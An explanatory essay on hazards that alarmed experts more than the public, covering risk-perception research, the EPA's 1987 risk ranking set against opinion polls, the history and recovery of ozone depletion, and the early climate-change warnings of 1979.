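# Hazards where scientists were more alarmed than the public

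## The usual gap between experts and the public, and its reverse

One of the oldest findings in research on risk perception is that specialists and the public often disagree about how dangerous something is. Usually the public worries more. The standard examples are nuclear power and chemical waste, which the public has rated as far more dangerous than specialists have, and many studies have tried to explain why. For a smaller set of hazards, such as ozone depletion, climate change, radon gas in homes, pandemics and antibiotic resistance, scientists have often been more alarmed than the people they were warning.

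A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a gas, a virus or a technology. Its risk combines how likely it is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. The gap between experts and the public is ordinary when the public rates a hazard as more serious than experts do, and reversed when experts rate it as more serious. Neither term implies that the experts are right.

The definition of risk doesn't specify how to combine likelihood with severity, and specialists have no single rule for it. Suppose one hazard is certain to kill ten people a year, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing ten thousand. Both have an expected loss of ten deaths a year, so someone who compares averages will call them equal, but someone who compares worst outcomes will call the second a thousand times worse. Ann Bostrom points out in *Risk Perceptions* (1997) that experts can reach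 different conclusions in this way even when they agree on the harms and the probabilities.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists have studied lay judgements mainly by the psychometric method, which Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues set out in 1978. Volunteers score a list of hazards for overall riskiness and then on other scales: whether people run the risk by choice, whether they can control it, whether it could kill many at once, how new it is, and how well scientists understand it. The researchers average the volunteers' scores for each hazard and look for scales that rise and fall together. Hazards that score as catastrophic also tend to score as uncontrollable, involuntary and fatal, so a single dimension, dread, can represent those scales. A second dimension, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood.

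People generally rate a hazard as riskier the more dread it evokes, whatever its death toll. Some of their disagreement with experts comes from errors of fact. People judge how common an event is by how easily they remember one, and they tend to overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones. But Bostrom's review of the evidence also found that lay people can roughly rank hazards by annual deaths. Their risk ratings depend on the potential for catastrophe and the lack of control as well, so correcting their figures would not by itself remove the gap.

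The usual gap is widest for nuclear power. Flynn's *Public Perception of Risk* describes a comparison in which 40 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and 15 national experts on risk assessment ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. The League members ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The gap is similar for chemical waste. Project Learning Tree's *Things Aren't Always What They Seem* reproduces, for school students, an exercise in which American adults and professionals at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rated 24 risks. The public placed hazardous waste sites first, and the professionals placed them nineteenth. This waste arrives without the neighbours' consent, can contaminate slow-moving groundwater for a very long time, and usually has an identifiable company behind it. Few people living nearby see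 any benefit from it.

Radiation produces the usual gap between experts and the public when it comes from a reactor, and the reverse when it comes from a hospital X-ray machine or the soil under a house. The League members ranked nuclear power first and X-rays twenty-second, while the experts ranked X-rays seventh. In *The perception gap*, Slovic (2012) describes a general pattern in surveys: the public rates nuclear power and nuclear waste as riskier than most radiation experts do, and rates medical X-rays and natural radon as less risky. Slovic, a psychologist who helped found the psychometric approach, attributes the difference partly to trust in whoever manages the technology and partly to the direct benefit people get from it.

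### The EPA's ranking of 1987

The first clear measurement of reversed gaps across a whole field came from the EPA's effort to set its own priorities. In 1986 Lee Thomas, then head of the agency, commissioned a comparison of every major environmental problem it might tackle. For the resulting report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 career managers and specialists divided the field into 31 problems and judged each on four kinds of risk: cancer, other harm to health, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as corroded materials and lost visibility. Richard Morgenstern, who directed the study, details its method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987). Four work groups, one for each kind of risk, met over about nine months. They judged the risk that remained with existing controls in place and did not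 try to add the four kinds together.

The EPA then compared the results with polls that the Roper Organization, a commercial polling firm, had conducted between 1984 and 1986. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, published both lists in *Environmental Risk*, a November 1987 special issue of EPA Journal. The table below pairs the main items on Roper's 15-item list with the nearest problem on the staff's list.

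| Problem | Public rank, 1984–86 | EPA staff judgement, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium to low |
| Water pollution | 2 | Low for health, high for ecology and welfare |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3 | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Outdoor air pollution | 4 | High to medium overall |
| Oil tanker spills | 5 | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Exposure to pollutants at work | 6 | High for health, low for ecology and welfare |
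| Pesticide-treated food | 7 | High to medium overall |
| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High for health, low for ecology and welfare |
| Chemicals in consumer products | 11 | High for health, low for ecology and welfare |
| Global warming | 15 | Low for health, high for ecology and welfare |
| Ozone depletion | Not on the list | High to medium overall |

The public ranked chemical waste at the top of its list of concerns and global warming at the bottom, while EPA staff ranked them in roughly the reverse order. The agency's spending had followed the public's ranking. In 1987 it was spending several billion dollars on waste cleanup and several million on indoor air pollution and climate change, Leslie Roberts reported in Science in 1990.

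The table is weaker evidence on individual hazards than it looks. Roper's list had no entry for ozone depletion, so the comparison cannot show a gap there in either direction. It had no entry for radon either. Bostrom and others use "indoor air pollution" as the nearest match, which is reasonable, but respondents could have been thinking of cigarette smoke or paint fumes. The staff treated radon and other indoor pollution as separate problems and rated both high for health. Global warming is the only hazard that appears as the same item on both lists, and the staff's high rating for it covered ecology and welfare but excluded health.

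### A second ranking and a poll from March 1990

William Reilly, who took over the EPA in 1989, asked the agency's outside scientific advisers, the Science Advisory Board, to check the ranking. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), a committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers sharply criticised the earlier work. The staff had drawn up their 31 problems to match the EPA's existing laws and programmes, so they were comparing pollutants, such as those in outdoor air, with sources of pollution, such as oil spills, and with groups of people, such as workers. William Cooper, the ecologist who chaired the subcommittee on ecology and welfare, told *Science* that the division "makes no damn scientific sense". The staff had also left out habitat destruction and the loss of species.

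Even so, the committee's own list was much the same. It ranked climate change, ozone depletion, habitat destruction and species loss as the top risks to ecology and welfare because all four were regional or global in scale and would take a very long time to repair. Indoor pollution, including radon, was among its four best-supported high risks to health. It rated oil spills and groundwater pollution as low risks to ecology and welfare. The list has some value as a second opinion from outside the agency, but the committee used much the same thin data, and Allen, on loan from the EPA, coordinated its staff.

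A US poll from March 1990 lets us compare public opinion with this second list, this time with ozone and radon as separate items. The table *Comparing perceptions of risk*, which credits *Science* for its American figures, gives the share of respondents who called each of 16 problems "very serious". Hazardous waste sites came first at 66 percent. Ozone depletion, nuclear accidents and oil spills were each at 60 percent. Climate change was at 48 percent, indoor air pollution at 22 and radon at 17, the lowest figure. The table also gives British figures from May 1989, when 56 percent said they were "very worried" about the ozone layer and 44 percent about climate change.

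The hazards that looked in 1987 like a single neglected group differ in these numbers. By 1990 there was almost no reversed gap on ozone, since the public, like the scientists, placed it near the top. Radon shows a reversed gap however the numbers are read. Whether climate change does depends on whether one looks at its rank or the level of public concern. Roberts wrote in *Science* that the public put it near the bottom, and it did rank twelfth of the 16, but nearly half of those asked called it very serious.

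Other polling supports the order of these concerns more than their exact levels. In a 1989 Gallup poll, 69 percent of Americans said they worried "a great deal" about soil and water contaminated by toxic waste, 51 percent about damage to the ozone layer and 35 percent about the greenhouse effect. The order is the same as in the March 1990 poll, but the last two figures are 9 and 13 points lower. The wording of the question and the time between the polls probably each explain some of the difference.

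### How far such comparisons can be trusted

The EPA staff and the poll respondents were answering different questions. The staff deliberately left out whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fair, and what benefits came with it, all of which matter to lay judgement. They also estimated harm to the whole country. They rated hazardous waste medium to low because relatively few people lived close enough to a site to be affected, and they double-checked that rating because they knew how strongly the public felt. They accepted that the risk was very serious in certain places, so someone who lives beside such a site and ranks it first is not contradicting them.

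The two lists also differ because the staff counted only the risk left after existing controls. The risk from surface water pollution by factories and towns looked fairly small in 1987 partly because the country had spent heavily on controlling it. A citizen who calls water pollution very serious may mean that it would be dangerous to stop controlling it. Morgenstern did not think this explained the low rating for waste, where the risk seemed small even without a long history of spending.

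Much of the ranking was informed guesswork, as its makers admitted. For toxic air pollutants, the work groups had reasonably good data on about 30 chemicals, which together posed a moderately high risk, and little or nothing on hundreds or thousands of others. They had to decide whether the 30 were a small sample of a much larger danger or the worst of the lot, which the EPA had studied first. Roberts notes that the groups were certain their second problem was worse than their thirteenth, but never claimed to be certain it was worse than their third. Accounts of the ranking differ even on broad categories. Allen's lists put accidental releases of toxic chemicals among the mixed or medium-to-low risks, while Morgenstern names them among the relatively high risks that the EPA was neglecting. The gap between waste and radon is probably too wide to be explained by errors of this size, but smaller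 differences between the lists mean little.

The direction of the gap also depends on the experts' profession and the kind of harm. Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith found in 1993 that life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste riskier than other scientists did, and that university scientists saw more risk in them than scientists who worked as business consultants. *Expert vs. public perception of population health risks in Canada* (Krewski, Turner and colleagues, 2012) compared the survey answers of 75 physicians and 50 toxicologists with those of the general public. The public saw more risk in most of 30 health hazards, including pesticides and nuclear power plants, while the experts saw more in smoking, obesity, physical inactivity and poverty. On a separate question about climate change as a risk to Canadians' health, the public again saw more risk, averaging 2.77 on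 a four-point scale compared with the experts' 2.41. That fits the EPA staff's view that climate change ranked low for health and high for ecology and welfare.

Many of these gaps may have little to do with expertise. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the literature in 2001 and concluded that the evidence for differences between experts and the public was weak, and that social and demographic background probably explained much of what researchers had found. The Canadian sample illustrates this concern, since two thirds of the experts were men, more than four fifths had been to graduate school, and only 75 of the 1,500 physicians who received a questionnaire replied. Experts and the public also agreed more than their averages suggest. Both ranked smoking first and obesity second, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order.

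People can call a hazard serious without having it on their minds. Researchers use "salience" to mean how readily an issue comes to mind and how high people place it among their concerns. The polls of the 1980s and 1990 named each hazard and asked for a reaction, so they measured how serious people thought the hazards were, not their salience. The two can differ widely. In Roper's polls, 76 percent called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 36 percent knew of toxic waste problems in their own community, and only 16 percent thought any was close enough to threaten their own health. The 60 percent for ozone in March 1990 needs the same caution. Governments had already agreed to limit the chemicals responsible by then, so the figure doesn't show how many people cared when the first warnings appeared.

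## Ozone depletion, from spray cans in 1974 to the Montreal Protocol and after

In June 1974, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in a short *Nature* paper that the gases used to push hairspray and deodorant out of spray cans would drift upwards for decades and then destroy ozone. Nobody had measured any ozone loss, but many Americans stopped buying spray cans over the next two or three years, before any national law took effect. The issue then faded for several years, until British scientists found a loss over Antarctica that no one had predicted.

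### How a stable gas destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, which starts roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. Rowland explained his theory to general readers in *Our Fragile Atmosphere*, the December 1986 issue of EPA Journal. He wrote that all the ozone in the atmosphere would form a layer only three millimetres thick if compressed into a pure gas. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, a band of ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

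Chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 to replace ammonia in refrigerators. CFCs don't burn, have very low toxicity and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, air conditioners, foam and cleaning fluids for circuit boards. Molina and Rowland realised that the stability of CFCs also made them dangerous.

Their argument began with air samples that the British scientist James Lovelock took in 1971 and 1972 on a voyage from Britain to Antarctica. He found traces of CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, along the whole route. Rowland noticed that the amount in the air was close to the total ever manufactured, so little was removing it. Molina checked the processes that normally clean the lower atmosphere and found that none of them worked on CFCs. Rain doesn't wash them out, the usual oxidants in air don't attack them, and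 the sunlight that reaches the ground doesn't break them down, so they drift upwards.

High in the stratosphere, sunlight still contains the short-wave ultraviolet that ozone and oxygen filter out lower down. This light splits CFC molecules and frees chlorine atoms. Within a second or two a free chlorine atom (Cl) meets an ozone molecule (O₃) and takes one of its oxygen atoms, leaving chlorine monoxide (ClO) and ordinary oxygen (O₂). The chlorine monoxide then meets a single oxygen atom (O) and gives up its own:

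Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net result: O₃ + O → 2 O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start the cycle again. Rowland estimated that one atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before the cycle ends. This usually happens when the chlorine forms a stable compound that sinks and washes out in rain. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, then at the University of Michigan, had already described this cycle for chlorine from rockets and volcanoes, but Molina and Rowland identified a much larger source.

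Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, and that concentrations would reach 10 to 30 times the 1974 level if releases continued. Because the gases rise slowly, ozone loss would keep growing for years after production ended. Waiting for measurable damage would therefore mean accepting much more of it, which was the best reason to act on the theory alone. The theory's weak point was the size of the effect, because chlorine is one of many substances that react in the stratosphere. By 1986, Rowland noted, computer models had to include more than 160 reactions to reproduce measurements taken there.

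### American shoppers and the 1978 ban

The paper got little attention until September 1974, when Molina and Rowland presented their work at an American Chemical Society meeting and newspapers and television reported it. Spray cans then accounted for at least half of American CFC use. That October, a character in *All in the Family*, one of the country's most popular television comedies, blamed his wife's hairspray for damaging the ozone. By one often-repeated account, Congress received more letters about the issue than about anything since the Vietnam War.

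American companies filled about 2.9 billion aerosol cans in 1973, the peak year, and about 2.4 billion in 1975. Output stayed near the lower level for the rest of the decade. Use of CFC propellants fell further because manufacturers also switched many of the remaining cans to other gases. Histories often say that demand fell by half, or even two thirds, before the ban, which is plausible for cans containing CFCs but looks too high for all spray cans.

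In June 1975 the household-products company S.C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs, and it labeled its cans to say so. The change cost it little, since most of its products already used other propellants. Its competitors also had cheap alternatives. Hydrocarbons such as butane cost less than CFCs, though they catch fire easily, and deodorant also works from a pump or a roll-on stick. Oregon passed the first state ban the same month.

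The federal government moved more slowly. In June 1975 a government task force concluded that there was legitimate cause for concern, but left the decision until the National Academy of Sciences had reported. In September 1976 the Academy supported the theory and advised waiting up to two more years before regulating. Federal agencies announced a ban anyway, and issued the final rules in March 1978. From that autumn, companies could no longer make CFCs for aerosols, except for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foam or solvents.

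The fall in aerosol sales had other causes besides the ozone warning. Production had peaked in 1973, the year before the warning. A recession ran from late 1973 to early 1975, and the oil shock raised the cost of making and shipping cans. In 1974 regulators banned vinyl chloride, a propellant in some hairsprays, because it caused a rare liver cancer, and that may have put some buyers off aerosols altogether. But sales didn't recover when the economy did, which is hard to explain by the recession. Companies also advertised their new products as safe for the ozone layer, so they evidently thought customers cared. The recession explains some of the initial drop, but the warning was probably the main cause of the lasting decline, though nobody has measured the two effects separately with any precision.

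Even a modest share of that fall would be a remarkable response to a theory about an invisible gas. Changing what one buys is also stronger evidence of concern than calling a named hazard serious in a poll. But this was a very small sacrifice to make for the environment. The same households kept buying refrigerators and cars with CFC air conditioning, for which no easy replacement was on sale.

### A weaker response in Europe

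Sweden, Norway and Canada restricted CFC aerosols at about the same time as the United States. Britain and France, both home to large CFC producers, had no comparable consumer movement and resisted controls. In 1980 the European Community agreed to cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 percent from the 1976 level and to freeze production capacity. These steps required little change, because aerosol use had already dropped by most of that amount and factories had enough idle capacity to raise output by more than half under the freeze. In the mid-1980s spray cans still accounted for about half of the CFCs used in the Community.

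The chemistry was the same on both sides of the Atlantic, so it cannot explain why opinion differed. Americans had already heard about the ozone layer in 1971, when critics of a planned American supersonic airliner claimed that its exhaust would damage the layer. In Britain and France the same claim threatened Concorde, their own supersonic airliner, and officials there had some reason to suspect that American environmental alarms served American industry. It is hard to say how much this shaped opinion among ordinary shoppers.

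Britons later behaved much as Americans had. In 1988 Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, published lists of aerosols with and without CFCs and threatened a boycott. Within weeks, the main British toiletry makers promised to stop using the gases. By then the ozone hole was famous and substitutes were well proven. Still, the episode suggests that British shoppers' inaction in the 1970s had more to do with the lack of a campaign and a clear alternative than with an inability to care.

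### The estimates fall and attention lapses

The National Academy of Sciences reported on ozone four times between 1976 and 1984, each time estimating how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if CFC releases continued at roughly the same rate.

| Report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7 percent, with a range of 2 to 20 | |
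| 1979 | About 16 percent | A reaction that leaves more chlorine active turned out to be much faster than chemists had thought |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 percent | New measurements implied less hydroxyl, a reactive molecule that frees chlorine from stable compounds |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 percent | Further revisions to reaction rates, and models that included other gases |

The estimate more than doubled and then fell by about four fifths within five years. Nearly all of the change came from laboratory measurements of the rates of particular reactions, and no observation of the ozone layer could yet show which figure was right. A reader of the 1984 report could reasonably have concluded that the danger had shrunk, though a more cautious reader would have noticed how much the estimate had changed and trusted the latest figure no more than the earlier ones.

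The low estimates of ozone loss, 2 to 4 percent, also assumed constant CFC releases, so they were little help in predicting the loss if releases kept rising. World production of the two main CFCs fell after 1974 as aerosol use declined, but began to rise again around 1983 as other uses grew. In 1986 EPA Journal reported that atmospheric CFCs were increasing by 5 to 7 percent a year.

American interest had faded by then. The 1978 ban covered the one use of CFCs that most people knew about, and many seem to have believed it solved the problem. In 1980 the EPA proposed limiting CFC production for all uses. Companies that made or used the gases formed a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, did not pursue the proposal. DuPont, the largest producer, wound down its search for substitutes around the same time.

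Rowland and some others kept pressing for controls in these years, but official scientific estimates of ozone depletion fell along with public interest. Neither scientists nor the public could see at the time how the estimates were mistaken. Because concern had fallen in both groups, the gap between informed and lay opinion in 1984 was probably smaller than the later history makes it look.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

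In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that spring ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. Their measurements came from a ground instrument that the station had run since 1957. American satellites had recorded the same low values, but the data-processing software had flagged them as possible errors. American and Japanese scientists soon confirmed the finding from their own records.

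None of the models had predicted anything like the ozone hole. They had projected a global average loss of a few percent over many decades, mostly about 40 kilometres up. The hole was a seasonal loss of almost half the ozone over Antarctica, centred about 20 kilometres up. Scientists proposed three kinds of explanation: a natural cycle linked to the sun, air movements that brought ozone-poor air up from below, and chlorine from CFCs. Four American teams went to Antarctica in 1986 to test them. In late October they told reporters by satellite link that the evidence fitted neither the solar theory nor a purely meteorological one. They thought a chemical cause was likely, but would not yet say that CFCs were responsible.

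The models had left out reactions on the surface of ice. In 1986 Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist, and her colleagues proposed that these reactions happen on clouds that form in the very cold air of the Antarctic winter. In most of the stratosphere, most chlorine is held harmlessly in two stable compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. On cloud particles the two react and release chlorine gas, which the first sunlight of spring splits into atoms. Molina and Rowland's original cycle runs slowly over Antarctica because the weak spring sun produces few single oxygen atoms. In laboratory work published in 1987, Molina and his wife, Luisa Molina, found another cycle, in which two chlorine monoxide molecules join together and sunlight breaks up the pair, releasing both chlorine atoms.

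The 1974 theory was therefore right about which chemicals and which element would destroy ozone, but not about where the damage would be worst. The case is useful for judging warnings made before any harm is visible. When the hole appeared, scientists' best estimate of the harm was too low because nobody had thought to include one of the processes involved.

### A treaty before the cause was known

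About twenty governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared. The convention committed them to share research and take unspecified "appropriate measures", but set no limits on CFCs. Talks on limits opened in Geneva in December 1986. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, wrote that month in EPA Journal that the agency saw no imminent danger and did not want to create undue alarm. He still wanted controls, because by the time harm to health or the environment became obvious, it might be too late for adequate action.

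Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and 24 countries and the European Community signed it at once. They agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by a fifth in the mid-1990s, and halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave outsiders a reason to join. The treaty also required regular scientific reviews, so that members could tighten the limits without negotiating a new one.

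On the day the Montreal Protocol was signed, an American research plane, a converted spy plane, was flying into the ozone hole from Punta Arenas in Chile. It had been making such flights since August to measure ozone and chlorine monoxide. In August, chlorine monoxide inside the polar air was already far above normal, but the ozone was mostly intact. By mid-September the ozone there had collapsed, and even small rises in chlorine monoxide along the plane's path matched drops in ozone. A natural air current could have lowered the ozone, but it would not have produced that much chlorine monoxide. The scientists announced their results about two weeks after the signing.

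The delegates had therefore agreed to halve CFC use before anyone had shown that CFCs caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later said they had deliberately kept the hole out of their case because its cause was still uncertain. They relied on the older theory and its global projections. But the hole probably influenced them anyway. They had all seen the satellite images, and Rowland wrote in 1986 that the discovery had "once again focused public attention" on ozone.

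Evidence of wider damage came in March 1988 from the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA. The panel rechecked nearly two decades of ground and satellite records. After allowing for natural cycles and faulty instruments, it found that ozone over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986, and by as much as 6 percent in winter. These latitudes include most of the United States and Europe. The losses were larger than the models had predicted for that date.

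In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they harmed health. Three senators later asked it to keep that promise, but on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. The panel reported on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont said it would stop making the gases altogether. In London in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Two years later they brought the date for rich countries forward to the start of 1996.

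### Why governments agreed

Public alarm explains the American aerosol ban better than it explains the treaty. Shoppers had already moved away from CFC aerosols when the ban came, so it mostly confirmed a change in the market. In the 1980s few people were boycotting CFC products, and the polls that placed ozone near the top of environmental worries came after the treaty. Politicians still had reason to fear the public. In May 1987 reports that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats and sunglasses over a treaty brought widespread ridicule, and a week later the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a strong agreement. Skin cancer was easy for voters to understand, and President Reagan had recently had growths removed from his nose. Public concern probably limited how far opponents in Washington could go, but it had little effect on the treaty's terms.

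Agreement among scientists had grown by 1987, but it covered only the basic chemistry and the likelihood of some ozone loss, not the cause of the hole or the size of future losses. For years national academies, government departments and international bodies had published separate reports with different conclusions. In 1986 NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and other agencies issued a joint assessment by about 150 scientists, which made it harder for a government to pick the report that suited it. Reiner Grundmann, a sociologist who has compared ozone and climate policy, stresses that governments acted under uncertainty, as a precaution, and that full consensus followed the first regulations. The dates support him, but stronger evidence does seem to have driven the later and much deeper cuts, since the limits agreed in 1990 followed the aircraft measurements and the Ozone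 Trends Panel.

Cheap substitutes can't be the whole answer, because they did not yet exist for most uses other than spray cans. In a 1986 issue of EPA Journal, Rowland pointed to HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine that several companies had patented, but no one was making it on a large scale. In the same issue, Richard Barnett, who chaired the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, wrote that there was "ample time to develop effective solutions" and that early limits could push companies towards more toxic chemicals or higher energy use. He put the yearly value of American goods and services that relied to some extent on CFCs at more than $28 billion.

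Replacements arrived faster than he expected once the treaty guaranteed a market for them. In early 1988, for example, the telephone company AT&T announced that a solvent made partly from citrus peel could replace much of the CFC it used to clean circuit boards. In 1987 it mattered that people believed companies would find affordable substitutes within a few years. DuPont had encouraged that belief in 1986 by saying it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created the demand.

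The legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts most weight on American cost-benefit estimates. The EPA projected in 1986 that if CFC use kept growing, Americans would suffer 40 million cases of skin cancer and 800,000 deaths from it over the next 88 years. Government economists estimated that preventing harms on that scale would be worth trillions of dollars, while controls would cost tens of billions. By these estimates, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. The figures depended on assumptions about a century of CFC growth and the money value of a life, but the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that large errors would not have changed the conclusion. The estimates helped win over an administration that disliked regulation.

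They explain Europe's position less well. The Community still used half its CFCs in spray cans, so it could have made deep cuts more cheaply than the United States, and Europeans sunburn at least as easily as Americans. Yet Britain and France held out for weaker limits. European producers exported about a third of their output and stood to lose those markets, and the two governments gave that loss more weight than the benefits to their citizens. West Germany also had a large chemical industry, but it stopped defending the CFC producers and so helped move the Community towards a deal.

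Commercial interest also explains why American companies changed their position in 1986. The Alliance's stated aims included preventing unilateral regulation that would injure American firms "to the benefit of our international competition". Such regulation was a real possibility, because environmental lawyers had sued the EPA and the agency had committed to decide by November 1987 whether to impose further domestic limits. If limits were coming, American producers preferred that their rivals face them too. In September 1986 the Alliance endorsed an international cap on growth.

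DuPont also had a commercial reason to give up CFCs, which brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, while the newer chemicals would sell at higher prices and face fewer competitors. But its conduct doesn't fit very well with some writers' conclusion that it wanted the ban for profit. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes when the threat of regulation receded around 1980, and it was still defending CFCs three weeks before it gave them up. Regulation, or the expectation of it, seems to have created the commercial interest, which then made further regulation easier.

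The American aerosol ban links several of these explanations. It ended the cheapest and most visible use of CFCs, leaving American firms with less to defend than European ones and more to gain from worldwide rules. Consumers who switched to roll-on deodorant in 1975 could not have foreseen this. Their response had faded long before the treaty talks began, but it had changed the position from which the United States negotiated.

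### The state of recovery

Every country has now joined the protocol. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that members have phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol covers. The amount of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The decline is slow because the gases last for decades, as Molina and Rowland explained in 1974.

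In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues modeled a world without controls, in which CFC production grew by 3 percent a year. In their simulation, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The actual global loss stayed at around 5 percent or less. The simulation can't be checked against observations, but the chemistry behind it is now well tested, and halving the assumed growth rate would mostly delay the outcome rather than prevent it.

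The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to recovery, as the last two years show. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The missing ozone peaked on 29 September at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average yearly maximum of 50.1 million tonnes between 1990 and 2010. In November, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) reported that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 25 million square kilometres during the peak season, more than twice the area of the United States.

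Weather accounted for most of the difference. The hole forms inside the polar vortex, a ring of wind that traps very cold air over Antarctica. In 2026 the large atmospheric waves that usually disturb the vortex were weak. Newman estimated that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels. Ozone within the hole was also less depleted than in the record holes of 10 or 20 years ago.

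An international panel of scientists assesses the ozone layer for the UN every four years. The executive summary of its latest report is out, and the full text is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). In its previous report, from 2022, the panel projected that under current policies ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

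Newer research suggests that the last of those dates may be too early. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reported in September that rising leaks from this use, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

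Scientists can detect such leaks only if they keep measuring the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although reported production was close to zero. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where it soon stopped. The measuring network has gaps, especially in poorer countries, and WMO has warned that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations but could not agree on how host countries would run them, and adopted no decision.

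## Climate change since 1979: growing scientific agreement and a divided public

In July 1979, nine scientists met for a week at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to assess for the White House science office whether carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would warm the planet, as earlier studies had concluded. The group, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, found no reason to doubt that it would. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the work, wrote in the foreword to the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) that the oceans would slow the visible change, so "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

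In 1979, as with ozone in 1974, nobody could yet point to any harm. The world had, if anything, cooled since the middle of the century, according to the World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (2019). Since then, climate scientists have come to agree almost unanimously that people are warming the planet, while Americans have divided over it by party.

### The evidence behind the warning

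Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano, in March 1958. His first reading was 313 parts per million (ppm). The monthly average for May 2026 was 432 ppm, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). The level peaks every May, before northern plants take up carbon in summer, so yearly averages make a fairer comparison. NOAA (2024) puts the yearly average at 316 ppm for 1959, 337 for 1979 and 421 for 2023. The rise has sped up, from about 0.9 ppm a year in the 1960s to about 2.4 in the decade to 2023.

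Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the heat that the Earth's surface gives off, so less of it escapes to space. Scientists call the resulting imbalance radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. It grows with the logarithm of the concentration, because the gas already absorbs nearly all the heat at the wavelengths where it is most effective, and each further addition works mainly at the edges of that band. A standard approximation is:

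Forcing = 5.35 × ln(C ÷ C₀)

Here C₀ is the starting concentration, C is the new one and ln is the natural logarithm. For a doubling, C ÷ C₀ is 2 and ln 2 is about 0.693, so the formula gives 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. Every doubling has the same effect, whether from 280 to 560 ppm or from 560 to 1,120 ppm.

The concentration of carbon dioxide before industrialisation was about 280 ppm. By 1979 the forcing from added carbon dioxide was about 1 watt per square metre, or 27 percent of the forcing from a doubling of the concentration. By 2023 it was about 2.2 watts per square metre, or 59 percent, although the concentration was only half again as high as before industrialisation.

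A forcing of 3.7 watts would by itself warm the surface by a little over 1°C. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea that absorb more sunlight. Clouds also change, and their effect is the hardest to calculate. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, including these feedbacks. The Charney group estimated it to be "near 3℃ with a probable error of 1.5℃", a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2021 the IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate research, also gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

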